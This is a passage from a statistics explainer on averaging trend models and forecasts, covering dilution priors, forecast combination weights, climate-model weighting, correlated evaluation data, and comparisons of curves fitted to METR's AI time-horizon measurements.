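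In the simulation where copies worsened BMA's forecasts, Yao and colleagues used 15 data points and copied the candidate with mean 4. The true mean was 3.4, so the candidate with mean 3 was closer to the truth. If the 15 points average exactly 3.4, BMA gives the candidate with mean 4 18% of the weight when it appears once and 53% when it appears five times.

The last row of the table shows a risk of putting a prior on the stacking weights, which is otherwise useful for small data sets. A flat prior over six candidates gives each an expected weight of one sixth, so the five copies start with 83% of the weight between them, and seven data points can't change that share much. The analyst can avoid this by putting the flat prior on the split between the two ideas and then dividing each idea's share among its versions.

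*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) recommends stacking candidates that differ as much as possible, since the benefit depends only on the range of mixtures they can form. It advises against averaging a long list of weak candidates and suggests fitting one broad candidate that contains them all instead.

### Dilution priors

Users of BMA can deal with copies through the prior probabilities. George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, proposes spreading prior probability evenly over neighbourhoods of similar candidates, with each neighbourhood's share divided among its members.

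His motivating example is a regression with $p$ possible explanatory variables. The first is unrelated to the others, which are nearly identical to one another. Trying every subset gives $2^p$ candidates, but these fall into only four groups that really differ: no variables, the first variable alone, one or more of the look-alikes, and the first variable together with look-alikes. George would give each group a quarter of the prior probability. If all candidates instead get equal shares and $p=5$, the first variable alone gets 1/32, or about 3%, and every further look-alike halves that. The correct model then starts with very little prior probability if the outcome really depends on the first variable alone.

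George suggests three ways to build such a prior. One is to generate many random datasets and set each candidate's prior probability to the share of datasets in which it fits best among candidates of its size. Similar candidates then split the probability between them. Another is to lower the probability of any candidate whose variables are highly correlated with each other. This is much easier to compute, but it misses similar candidates built from different variables.

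The remaining method works for any candidates between which the analyst can define a distance. It makes each candidate's prior probability proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three candidates at equal distances from one another each get a prior of 1/3. If two of the three coincide, they get 1/4 each and the other gets 1/2.

To estimate roughly how this would affect Epoch AI's list, suppose the five accelerations are identical, the two candidates allowing a break are identical to each other, and the three families are equally far apart.

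| Prior | Straight line | Two candidates with a break | Five smooth accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per candidate | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Proportional to summed distances | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| Equal per family | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The distance rule removes only part of the imbalance here, because it still includes the distance from each member of a small family to every member of the large one. An analyst who wants each family to have an equal share has to set the shares directly, which requires deciding what the families are. The grouping isn't always obvious. Epoch AI's piecewise candidate, for example, can be either a straight line or a line with a break, so which family it belongs to depends on the data.

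Dilution is meant for averaging. For judging which of two candidates the data favour, George prefers equal prior probabilities, because the comparison should not depend on whether a third candidate is on the list. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) points out a related drawback for analysts who keep every variable whose total probability of belonging in the regression exceeds one half. Diluting a cluster makes its variable less likely to be kept, since each clone holds only part of the cluster's probability.

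Durlauf and colleagues used dilution to give equal prior probability to each theory of economic growth rather than to each regression. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports a later comparison of a uniform prior with two kinds of dilution prior on the same data. The three priors predicted about equally well but led to very different conclusions about which variables belonged in the regression. Dilution may therefore matter more for a claim such as "progress is probably accelerating" than for a forecast of the next AI system.

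For trend curves, it is hard to decide what counts as a copy. The hyperbola $\log h = a + b/(T-t)$, one of Epoch AI's eight curves, has a squared error of 0.200 when fitted to the seven constructed systems, against 0.199 for the bent curve. The two would count as copies under any distance measured on the fit. Two years after the last point, the hyperbola gives a horizon of about 110 hours and the bent curve gives 92. After five years, the hyperbola's horizon is about five times as long as the bent curve's, and after about 17 years it is infinite. An analyst forecasting the next release can safely merge the two. For a long-range forecast, the distance should be measured between their forecasts for the target date.

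### How much averaging can gain

Resemblance also limits what averaging can achieve, even when the weights are sensible. Suppose $K$ unbiased forecasts all have the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is the sum of $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, divided by $K^2$. As a fraction of $\sigma^2$, this is

$$\frac{K + K(K-1)\rho}{K^2} \;=\; \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

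The second term shrinks as the analyst adds forecasts, but the first never does.

| Correlation of errors | Variance left with 2 forecasts | With 8 | With any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82.5% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 95% |

Eight forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Averaging them reduces the typical error, the square root of the variance, by only 9%. Whatever the correlation, averaging two forecasts achieves half of the possible reduction in variance, and averaging three achieves two thirds. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a 1978 study by Libby and Blashfield, which found that, in practice, most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts.

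Epidemic forecasting shows the limit on a larger scale. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) measured the correlation between the errors of COVID-19 case forecasts in a collection run for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The average correlation was about 0.60 overall and 0.91 within the four clusters into which they sorted the forecasting methods. Dozens of research groups had in effect supplied a few kinds of forecast, because most used similar methods and the same surveillance data.

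Between April 2020 and November 2021, the CDC's combined forecast drew on 28 contributors. Its error was 0.66 times that of a simple rule that repeats the latest observation. On the same measure, the median contributor scored 0.87 and the best scored 0.67. According to the formula, averaging 28 forecasts with a correlation of 0.60 leaves 61% of the variance, or 78% of the typical error, which would reduce the median contributor's 0.87 to 0.68. This is close to 0.66 partly by luck, because the accuracy figures are for forecasts of deaths, the correlation is for forecasts of cases, and the contributors were biased and differed in accuracy.

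The combination gained a lot over the median contributor. Dudley and Eisenberg stress how little it gained over the best one, but nobody could have known in advance which contributor that would be. In influenza forecasting, the CDC's combined forecast came second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022, which is also respectable for a method that doesn't require picking a favourite.

The formula leaves out any fixed bias that all the forecasts share. All curves fitted to METR's horizons inherit the same errors in task length, and averaging the curves cannot remove them.

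### The best weights for two forecasts

If some forecasts are better than others, equal shares are not optimal in principle. Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 which weights minimise the error variance of the combination. For two unbiased forecasts with error sizes (standard deviations) $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the first should get

$$w_1=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

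and the second $1-w_1$. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the forecasts. When they are nearly the same forecast, it is close to zero, and small changes in the numerator move the weight a long way.

With $\rho=0.95$ and equal error sizes, each forecast gets a weight of 50%. If the second forecast's error size is 1.1 instead of 1.0, the weights become 137.5% and −37.5%. The negative weight makes sense because, when the errors are this closely correlated and the less accurate forecast is the higher of the two, both are probably too high, so the best combination lies below the more accurate one. The less accurate forecast gets a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger, here 1.0/1.1, or about 0.91.

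An analyst has to estimate the error sizes and the correlation from past forecasts. With only a dozen outcomes, chance can easily produce a 10% difference in error size, which moves the weight by 87.5 percentage points. If chance made the other forecast look better, the weights would swap.

The cost of this instability can be calculated. With normal errors and no bias, estimating the weights of $K$ forecasts from $n$ past outcomes raises the error variance above its minimum by an average fraction of

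$$\frac{K-1}{n-K}$$

For two forecasts and 12 outcomes that is 10%. The table applies it to the example, still with a correlation of 0.95.

| Weights | Error variance if the sizes are 1.0 and 1.1 | If both are 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.983 | 0.975 |
| All on whichever did better in 12 past cases | 1.033 | 1.000 |
| Equal | 1.075 | 0.975 |
| Bates–Granger, estimated from 12 past cases | 1.081 | 1.073 |

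Estimated weights perform worse than equal weights in both columns, even though the true optimum in the first column is far from 50%. The gap in that column is narrow and would disappear with 13 past cases. Picking the apparent winner does better than either weighting method in the first column, even though it selects the wrong forecast about one time in six. All of these differences are small because the two forecasts are so similar.

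Estimating weights adds variance, and the increase grows quickly with the number of candidates. Estimating weights for eight forecasts from 23 outcomes would raise the variance by 47% on average, and from 12 outcomes by 175%. Forbidding negative weights, as stacking does, makes the increase smaller. A trend with 23 data points also provides fewer than 23 past forecasts for estimating the weights.

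### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have found for decades that a plain average does at least as well as elaborate weights. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. The usual explanation is the estimation error just described. Smith and Wallis supported it in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009) with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. They also endorsed the common advice to ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. In the example with sizes 1.0 and 1.1, this gives nearly even weights of 55% and 45%, which are much more stable.

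According to *Forecast combinations*, Claeskens and colleagues later confirmed the role of estimation error in a theoretical framework that treats the weights as random. Formulas for optimal weights usually treat them as fixed. But if the weights depend on the same noise as the forecasts, a combination of unbiased forecasts can be biased, and its variance is larger than the formula implies. The review adds that estimation error can outweigh the possible gain from optimal weights only if that gain is small, and that Elliott found it often is. The gain over a plain average is zero when all forecasts have equal error variances and equal correlations, because the plain average is then optimal.

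*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work by Hendry and Clements showing that, apart from estimation error, optimal weights can also fail when every candidate is wrong and the data contain breaks, because weights learned before a break may not suit the period after it. Both conditions fit AI trends well.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) explains why standard tests of accuracy often fail to detect a difference between estimated and equal weights. Two combinations of the same candidates share most of their errors, and the uncertainty from fitting the candidates can obscure even large differences due to the weights. A finding of no difference is therefore weak evidence that the weights are unimportant.

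Studies of weighting also need to compare the weighted combination with an unweighted average of the same forecasts. *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean* (2026) summarises work on COVID-19 deaths in which weighted combinations often beat individual forecasts. An unweighted average often does too, so this result does not show that the weights helped. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) is better designed to test the weights because it includes the unweighted average as a benchmark.

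It is still unsafe to give every formula on a list an equal share. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) considers forecasts that perform equally well on average, an assumption it describes as a plausible default when evidence is thin. Under that assumption, the best weights maximise the expected disagreement within the combination. With one straight line and five copies of a bent curve, disagreement is greatest when the line gets half the weight and the copies share the other half, so the argument for equal weights applies to distinct ideas rather than to individual formulas.

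### Climate models

Climate scientists have gone furthest in weighting forecasts by both accuracy and independence. Their projections come from large simulations that institutions around the world run under common scenarios and submit to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). For years the standard practice was "model democracy", which gave every model equal weight.

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, argue that this practice wrongly assumes the climate models are independent, equally plausible and distributed around reality, with a range that represents the real uncertainty. Institutions share ideas and large blocks of code, so some climate models are closely related. Some models simulate almost no Arctic sea ice today, while others simulate more in 2100 than satellites observe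 now.

Their scheme gives climate model $i$ the weight

$$w_i \;\propto\; \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

where $D_i$ is its distance from observations and $S_{ij}$ its distance from climate model $j$. The numerator rewards accuracy. A climate model at distance $\sigma_D$ from the observations keeps 37% of the full weight, and one at twice that distance keeps 2%. The denominator counts effective copies. It is close to 1 for a climate model with no near relatives and exactly 2 for each of an identical pair, so that the two share one vote. On the idealised version of Epoch AI's list above, the denominator alone would give each of the three families a third.

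Knutti and colleagues tried the scheme on September Arctic sea ice. They measured accuracy by the ice's average extent from 1980 to 2013, its trend, and the pattern and variability of surface temperature. Under a medium emissions scenario, the unweighted projections for 2100 were too spread out to support a conclusion. The weighted projections pointed to a nearly ice-free September, with a 5–95% range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres.

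To choose $\sigma_D$, they treated each climate model in turn as the truth, weighted the others by how closely they matched its simulated past, and checked whether the weighted range contained its simulated future. A 5–95% range should do so about 90% of the time, and this criterion gave $\sigma_D=0.37$. But the pool still included close relatives of the model treated as the truth, which made the test too easy. With only one climate model per institution, the same test gave $\sigma_D=0.57$ and ranges about 20% wider. Closely related models can therefore distort the test of a weighting scheme as well as the weights.

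Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections*, applied an updated version to global temperature projections from 33 climate models in the project's sixth round. Under a very high emissions scenario, weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C and narrowed the 66% range by 13%, to 3.1–4.6 °C. Under a low emissions scenario, it lowered the average by 0.1 °C, to 1.0 °C, and narrowed the range by 24%.

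The most accurate climate model got about four times an equal share of the weight, and the three least accurate got less than a twentieth of an equal share. Weighting for accuracy caused most of the change in projected warming, because several climate models that warm strongly in the future matched the past badly. The correction for independence usually changed a weight by less than half. The main exception was MIROC6, a Japanese climate model with no close relatives, whose weight more than doubled.

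Brunner and colleagues also tested the correction by entering a second run of a climate model as if it were a new model. For MIROC6, the original's weight fell by almost half and no other weight changed, which is nearly the ideal result. For a German climate model related to many others, the original's weight fell by only about 20%. The weights of several other models also fell, and most of those models share components with the German one.

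To test whether weighting improves projections, one study used 27 climate models from the previous round as stand-ins for reality, excluding their direct successors. The median improvement over unweighted projections was 12% to 22%, depending on the scenario and period. In about 15% of cases the weighted projections scored worse, by up to 25%. In the worst case, weighting based on the stand-in's past favoured climate models with little warming, but the stand-in's future was warmer than the unweighted average.

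### Copied from each other, or both right

The main objection to the accuracy weights is that matching the past may not indicate skill at predicting the future. Knutti and colleagues accept that there is no agreed way to infer predictive skill from past accuracy, and that the choice of measures is partly subjective. They reply that irrelevant measures produce more or less random weights, which do little harm unless there are only a few climate models. This reply is weaker for AI forecasters, who have few trend curves to weight. Knutti and colleagues think equal weights may be safest when nobody knows which measures matter. They also want every weighted result published alongside the unweighted one.

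Testing against stand-ins can mislead if all the climate models lack the same process, because each may predict the others well even though it predicts reality badly. A test against real observations would fit the weights to data up to, say, 1990 and check them against later data. However, Knutti and colleagues note that the record is usually too short and that model developers have already seen the later data.

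A more basic problem with the independence weights is that they penalise any resemblance between two climate models, whether it comes from shared code or from both being close to the truth. Knutti and colleagues found that their results depended little on the strength of the penalty, since copies were much closer to each other than any climate model was to the observations. Other researchers have done the opposite, giving more weight to climate models near the average because they treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Brunner and colleagues concede that neither approach uses independence in its strict statistical sense.

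The problem is worse with fitted curves because most of them include the straight line as a special or limiting case. If the true trend is straight and the data show it clearly, all five of Epoch AI's accelerating curves flatten into nearly the same line. A penalty based on the fitted curves would then count them as duplicates and cut the straight line's share, while any curve that differed from the others because it had fitted the scatter would gain. It is safer to define the families by their formulas before fitting anything.

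## Data points that are not independent

Correlation between data points limits what an analyst gains from more data, just as correlation between forecasts limits the gain from averaging more of them. Eight attempts by one AI system at one task tend to have the same result. Results are also correlated across similar tasks, which require similar skills, and across AI systems from one developer or built on one base model, which share training data and methods. In most of the formulas so far, $n$ is the number of independent data points, so an analyst who counts each correlated point in full will be too confident.

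### Effective sample size

Suppose $n$ observations with variance $\sigma^2$ fall into groups of $m$. Two observations from the same group have correlation $\rho$, and observations from different groups are independent. Adding up variances and covariances, as for averaged forecasts, gives the variance of their average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

An average of independent observations would have the same variance if their number were

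$$n_\text{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

This is the effective sample size. It equals $n$ when $\rho=0$ and falls to the number of groups when $\rho=1$.

METR's roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families, or about 2.9 tasks per family. If all families were the same size and the within-family correlation $\rho$ were 0.5, the tasks would be equivalent to $230/(1+1.875\times0.5)$, or about 119, independent tasks.

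METR's task families contain between 1 and 20 tasks. Large families lower the effective sample size because they contain many correlated pairs. If five families had 20 tasks each, 55 had two and 20 had one, the 230 tasks would count as only 43 independent tasks. To limit this effect, METR weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, which would raise the count to 93 in this example.

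Repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated. For one of the success curves it tried, METR assumed a correlation of 0.1 between such attempts, beyond what the task's length predicts. At that correlation, eight attempts provide as much information as 4.7 independent ones. The true correlation may be higher. Of six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had not fully solved, Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at three and failed on every attempt at one. If the correlation were 0.7, eight attempts would provide only as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

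### Measured correlations

The value of 0.5 for task families is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated $\rho$ for two benchmarks. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, contains many school mathematics problems made from each template. For one small AI system, results on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. By the formula, 100 problems from ten templates are then equivalent to 13 independent ones. In repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when every problem had its own template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

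SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The correlation within a repository was only about 0.04, so 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. If METR's suite had task families of equal size, its 230 tasks would be equivalent to 96 independent tasks at a within-family correlation of 0.74, or about 214 at 0.04.

Differences in task difficulty may explain part of any such correlation. When Qiu adjusted for the difficulty of each programming task, the typical correlation within a repository fell from 0.034 to 0.012. METR's success curve already accounts for task length, so the relevant $\rho$ is the correlation that the curve does not explain.

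### AI systems with shared causes

The same formula applies to the points on a trend chart. Suppose 15 AI systems come from five developers, three from each, and deviations from the trend have a correlation of 0.5 among systems from the same developer. The 15 systems then count as 7.5 independent systems for estimating the average height of the trend.

For the growth rate, the correction also depends on release dates. With an ordinary straight-line fit and groups of equal size, the factor $1+(m-1)\rho$ becomes $1+(m-1)\rho\rho_t$, where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between release dates within a developer. If each developer releases three variants of one base model within a few weeks, $\rho_t$ is close to 1 and the effective number of data points is again about 7.5. If every developer's releases are spread over the whole period, $\rho_t$ is zero or slightly negative. In that case, a developer's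 lasting advantage raises all its points together and hardly changes the fitted slope.

A cause that affects every developer from a certain date is harder to handle. If all developers adopt a better training method for their new AI systems at about the same time, those systems' deviations from the old trend will be correlated. A break in the trend would produce the same pattern, and no correction for correlation can separate the two.

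Evaluators also test different AI systems on the same tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the frontier moved from a horizon of about one hour to about four hours during 2025, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but on none at tasks of two to four hours. The suite had only six tasks in the longer range, mostly from cybersecurity contests. If those tasks are unusually hard or easy for AI systems, every horizon estimate near that range will be off, and testing more systems on the same tasks will not average out the error.

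An error that affects all tasks would mostly shift the whole trend up or down, but one that affects only long tasks mainly changes the results for recent AI systems, so it can create or hide a bend in the trend.

### Which n belongs in BIC

A joint analysis of 15 AI systems, each making eight attempts at 230 tasks, has 27,600 outcomes. BIC adds a penalty of $\ln n$ for each parameter, which is 2.7 if $n$ is the number of AI systems, 5.4 if it is the number of tasks and 10.2 if it is the number of attempts. A broken line has two more parameters than a straight line, so it gets a better BIC only if it makes the data more than $n$ times as likely. That threshold is 15 for systems and 27,600 for attempts.

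For a question about the trend over time, $n$ in BIC should be the number of AI systems. The $\ln n$ term reflects how much the data narrow the likelihood's peak. More attempts make the estimate of each system's horizon more precise, but they do not reduce the real scatter of the systems around the trend. Once the horizons are precise, the uncertainty about the growth rate comes from that scatter, and only more systems can reduce it.

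The statistical literature on clustered data supports this choice. Jones (2011), in *Bayesian information criterion for longitudinal and clustered data*, replaces $n$ with an effective sample size between the number of subjects and the number of observations. In the BIC of Delattre, Lavielle and Poursat (2014), from *A note on BIC in mixed-effects models*, each parameter that describes how subjects vary adds the log of the number of subjects to the penalty, and each other parameter adds the log of the total number of observations. Here the AI systems are the subjects and the trend describes how their horizons vary, so a break date and a change in slope each add $\ln 15$. A steepness $\beta$ shared by all systems would add more, though less than $\ln 27{,}600$ if attempts at the same task are correlated.

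Treating correlated data as independent in the likelihood is more dangerous than using the wrong $n$ in the penalty. In the earlier example with 12 points, a break improved the fit by 4.87 and BIC favoured the line by 0.1. If the analyst enters every point eight times, the improvement in fit becomes 38.9, while the penalty for the break rises only from 5.0 to 9.1, because it grows with the logarithm of $n$. BIC now favours the break by 29.8, although there are no new data. AIC goes from favouring the break by 0.9 to favouring it by 34.9. Real attempts are not exact copies, but treating correlated attempts as independent also increases the apparent evidence much faster than the penalty.

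### Keeping only record-setting systems

Using only record-setting AI systems, as Epoch AI does for its frontier trends, creates another kind of dependence. A new system enters the data only if its measured value is above all earlier ones, so errors in earlier measurements affect which later systems are included.

Among record-setting AI systems, an overestimate tends to be followed by another overestimate. Suppose a new system is half a doubling better than the record-holder, and its measurement error has a standard deviation of half a doubling. If the record-holder's measured value is exact, the new system sets a record 84% of the time, and when it does, its measured value is too high by 0.14 doublings on average. If the record-holder's measured value is half a doubling too high, the new system sets a record only half the time, and when it does, its measured value is too high by 0.40 doublings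 on average.

Selection also reduces the scatter around the trend, because systems with unlucky measurements drop out. In the case with an exact record-holder, the standard deviation among the new records is about a fifth smaller than the true measurement error. An interval based on the remaining scatter will be too narrow.

A constant bias would raise the trend without changing its slope, but this bias grows when more AI systems compete for each record. With the same measurement error, the highest measurement among two equally capable systems is too high by 0.28 doublings on average, and among ten by 0.77. A rise from two releases to ten could thus add about half a doubling of apparent growth.

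Restricting the data to the frontier is still reasonable when the question is how good the best AI system will be, but selecting systems by their noisy measurements introduces bias. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR adds AI systems only when it thinks they are likely to push the frontier, although its log also includes some that were behind the frontier. Choosing systems before measuring them does not favour lucky measurements, so it avoids most of this bias. If the data contain only records, an analyst can simulate all releases from a fitted line, discard those that fail to set a record, and check how often the remaining points seem to show a break.

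### Resampling and clustered errors

METR calculates a confidence interval for a horizon with a hierarchical bootstrap. It resamples families, tasks and attempts in turn, as Kwa and colleagues did for the trend, and recalculates the task weights each time. Because related tasks are drawn by family, the interval reflects their correlation. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in each direction.

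METR runs this procedure separately for each AI system. This works for one system's horizon, but the systems share some errors, so their intervals can't be treated as independent when fitting a trend. To get an interval for the trend, the analyst should use the same resampled tasks for every system in each round, which preserves the shared errors. Resampling tasks does not account for the scatter of AI systems around the trend. Accounting for that scatter requires resampling systems or using a statistical model of how they vary.

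Clustered standard errors are a simpler alternative for an average score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the formula as

$$\text{SE}_\text{clust}^2=\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\;\sum_{i\ne j}(y_i-\bar y)(y_j-\bar y)$$

where the inner sum covers pairs of results from the same cluster. If related questions tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error increases.

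Both methods need many clusters. If all the data come from one cluster, the deviations from the average add up to zero and the clustered standard error is exactly zero, however uncertain the score really is. Qiu measured how quickly resampling deteriorates when 100 mathematics problems come from fewer templates:

| Templates | Problems per template | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
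|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 51% | 85% |

For 40 programming tasks, intervals made by resampling repositories contained the true value 53% of the time with two repositories and 0% of the time with one. METR's 80 families are a reasonable number overall, but far fewer contain tasks near the horizon of a frontier AI system. METR's intervals for such systems may therefore be too narrow, even though they are already wide.

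Qiu estimates $\rho$ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For the average success rate, this restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated sets of problems. Results from ten earlier AI systems were enough to predict the typical loss of precision on SWE-bench to within 3% when the tasks came from two or more repositories. The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76%.

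### Hierarchical Bayesian analysis

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It represents the groups explicitly. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the usual structure of evaluation data: responses belong to test items, items to tasks and tasks to broader domains, and the whole structure repeats for each AI system. For one AI system, a simple version for METR's data would be

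$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{success})=\beta(\log h-\log t)+u_\text{family}+v_\text{task}$$

where $\text{logit}\,p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $u$ and $v$ come from normal distributions centred on zero. The analyst estimates the spread of these distributions together with $h$ and $\beta$. If tasks within a family tend to succeed or fail together, the spread of $u$ is large and the horizon becomes more uncertain.

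The family effects are partially pooled, meaning that the estimate for each family is a compromise between its own results and the overall pattern. In the simplest case of an average score, the family's own results get the weight

$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, this is 50% for a family with one task and 95% for a family with 20. A small family is therefore unlikely to produce an extreme estimate by luck.

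*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical analyses with simpler methods on question-answering and agentic benchmarks. Methods that ignored groups in the data gave biased estimates, which could suggest false differences between AI systems. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the groups, but its estimates shifted substantially with the data available. On the agentic benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the available data.

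An analyst still has to choose which groups to include, and held-out predictions can help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology (2026)*, a trial that compared novices using AI systems with novices using only the internet, fitted four models to success and failure data from five tasks. Two described success rates for each task, and two described individual participants and their skill. Each pair had one model that treated tasks separately and one that partially pooled them. The participant-level model with pooling scored best on PSIS-LOO, an approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation. The same approach could test whether METR's data support separate family effects, provided that the analyst leaves out whole families, as METR did when it compared success curves.

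The hierarchy can also include the trend. Each AI system's $\log h$ then has a normal distribution around a line or a broken line, and the analyst fits the trend, the horizons and the task effects together. The estimated growth rate then reflects the uncertainty in the horizons and the task errors they share. But the number of AI systems stays the same, and with only five developers, the data provide little information about how much developers differ, so the result depends heavily on the prior for that spread. METR mentions Bayesian models among the more complex approaches it has not yet explored thoroughly.

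### Ordinary intervals on small evaluations

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, is unreliable when there are few test items, even if they are independent. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages are approximately normal in large samples. If an AI system gets all 20 questions right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for success rates, runs from 84% to 100%.

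Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and true success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. At 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same setup gives coverage of about 77% for ten questions and 50% for three. Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals performed well even with few questions.

When questions were clustered, intervals based on ordinary or clustered standard errors had poor coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian analysis that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. That test favoured the Bayesian method because its priors were the distributions that had generated the data. In further tests with mismatched priors, Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the ordinary intervals.

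*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a broader set of simulations, which Arawjo used to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for evaluations with 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all settings. When two AI systems answered the same pass-or-fail questions, none of the bootstrap intervals for the difference reached 95% coverage, even with 100 questions. For this comparison, Arawjo recommends an adjusted formula by Bonett and Price, which had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. The package reports no statistics for evaluations with fewer than 15 items.

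These results show that resampling cannot make up for a shortage of data, but they concern average scores and do not directly measure the coverage of METR's intervals for horizons. The Wilson and Bonett–Price intervals also assume independent items, so neither corrects for task families. If an AI system succeeds at 60% of 230 tasks, the ordinary margin of error is 6.3 percentage points when the tasks are independent and 8.8 points when the effective sample size is 119.

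## Which curve AI capability has followed over time

By April 2026, four comparisons had ranked trend shapes on public capability data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four shapes to METR's task results. Epoch AI tested its eight curves on four measures of capability. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted S-curves to METR's time horizons. An informal test used BIC to compare a straight line with a broken one on the same horizons.

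| Comparison | Data | Candidates | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | METR's task results | Line, quadratic, power law, S-curve | Leave-one-out elpd | All within about 6 points |
| Epoch AI | Epoch index, METR's horizons, a maths index, a coding index | Eight curves | Prediction error up to six months ahead | Separate lines for reasoning and other systems on three measures, one line on the fourth |
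| BIC test | METR's record-setting systems | Line, broken line | BIC | Broken line |
| Ge and colleagues | 15 of METR's systems | S-curve, exponential, three two-part curves | Squared error on the fitted data, in raw time | S-curve |

Three of the four rely on METR's measurements, so much of their disagreement comes from the candidates and the scores.

### Four shapes within six points

METR first estimates a horizon for each AI system and then fits a trend to the horizons. Moss did both in one Bayesian analysis, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each AI system has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a number for how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. A task's difficulty is the sum of a part that rises with the log of the time a human needs for it and a random term. The random term turned out to be large enough that a task one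 standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI systems as an average task 4.7 times as long.

In every candidate, abilities scatter around a trend over time, and only the trend differs. Ability behaves like the log of the horizon, so a straight line in ability again means exponential growth in the horizon. The power law can curve upward or downward, and in the S-curve ability levels off at a ceiling. The data end with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

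The four elpd scores lie within about 6 points of one another. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, is 0.067 for all four. Moss concludes that they fit equally well, but a 6-point difference may not be a tie. Pseudo-BMA would give a candidate with a 6-point lead a weight of 99.8%. The lead also exceeds Vehtari's threshold of 4, so whether it is meaningful depends on the standard error of the difference. Moss gives standard errors only for each candidate's score.

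Moss also doesn't say what he left out each time. If it was one attempt or one task, the AI system's other results stayed in the data and largely determined its estimated ability, whatever the trend. Suppose those results determine a system's horizon to within half a doubling, and systems scatter around the trend by one doubling. The trend then gets only a fifth of the weight in the estimate, so switching between two trends one doubling apart would change the estimate by only 0.2 doublings. Almost any reasonable trends would get nearly equal scores on such a test. Leaving out whole AI systems would test the trend much better, and 6 points would then be a large gap for so few systems. Analysts more often leave out single outcomes, because the calculation is easier.

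Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the measurements go back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the full series. Their scores were within about 3 points of each other. With the older systems included, the trend has a kink that no single smooth curve follows well.

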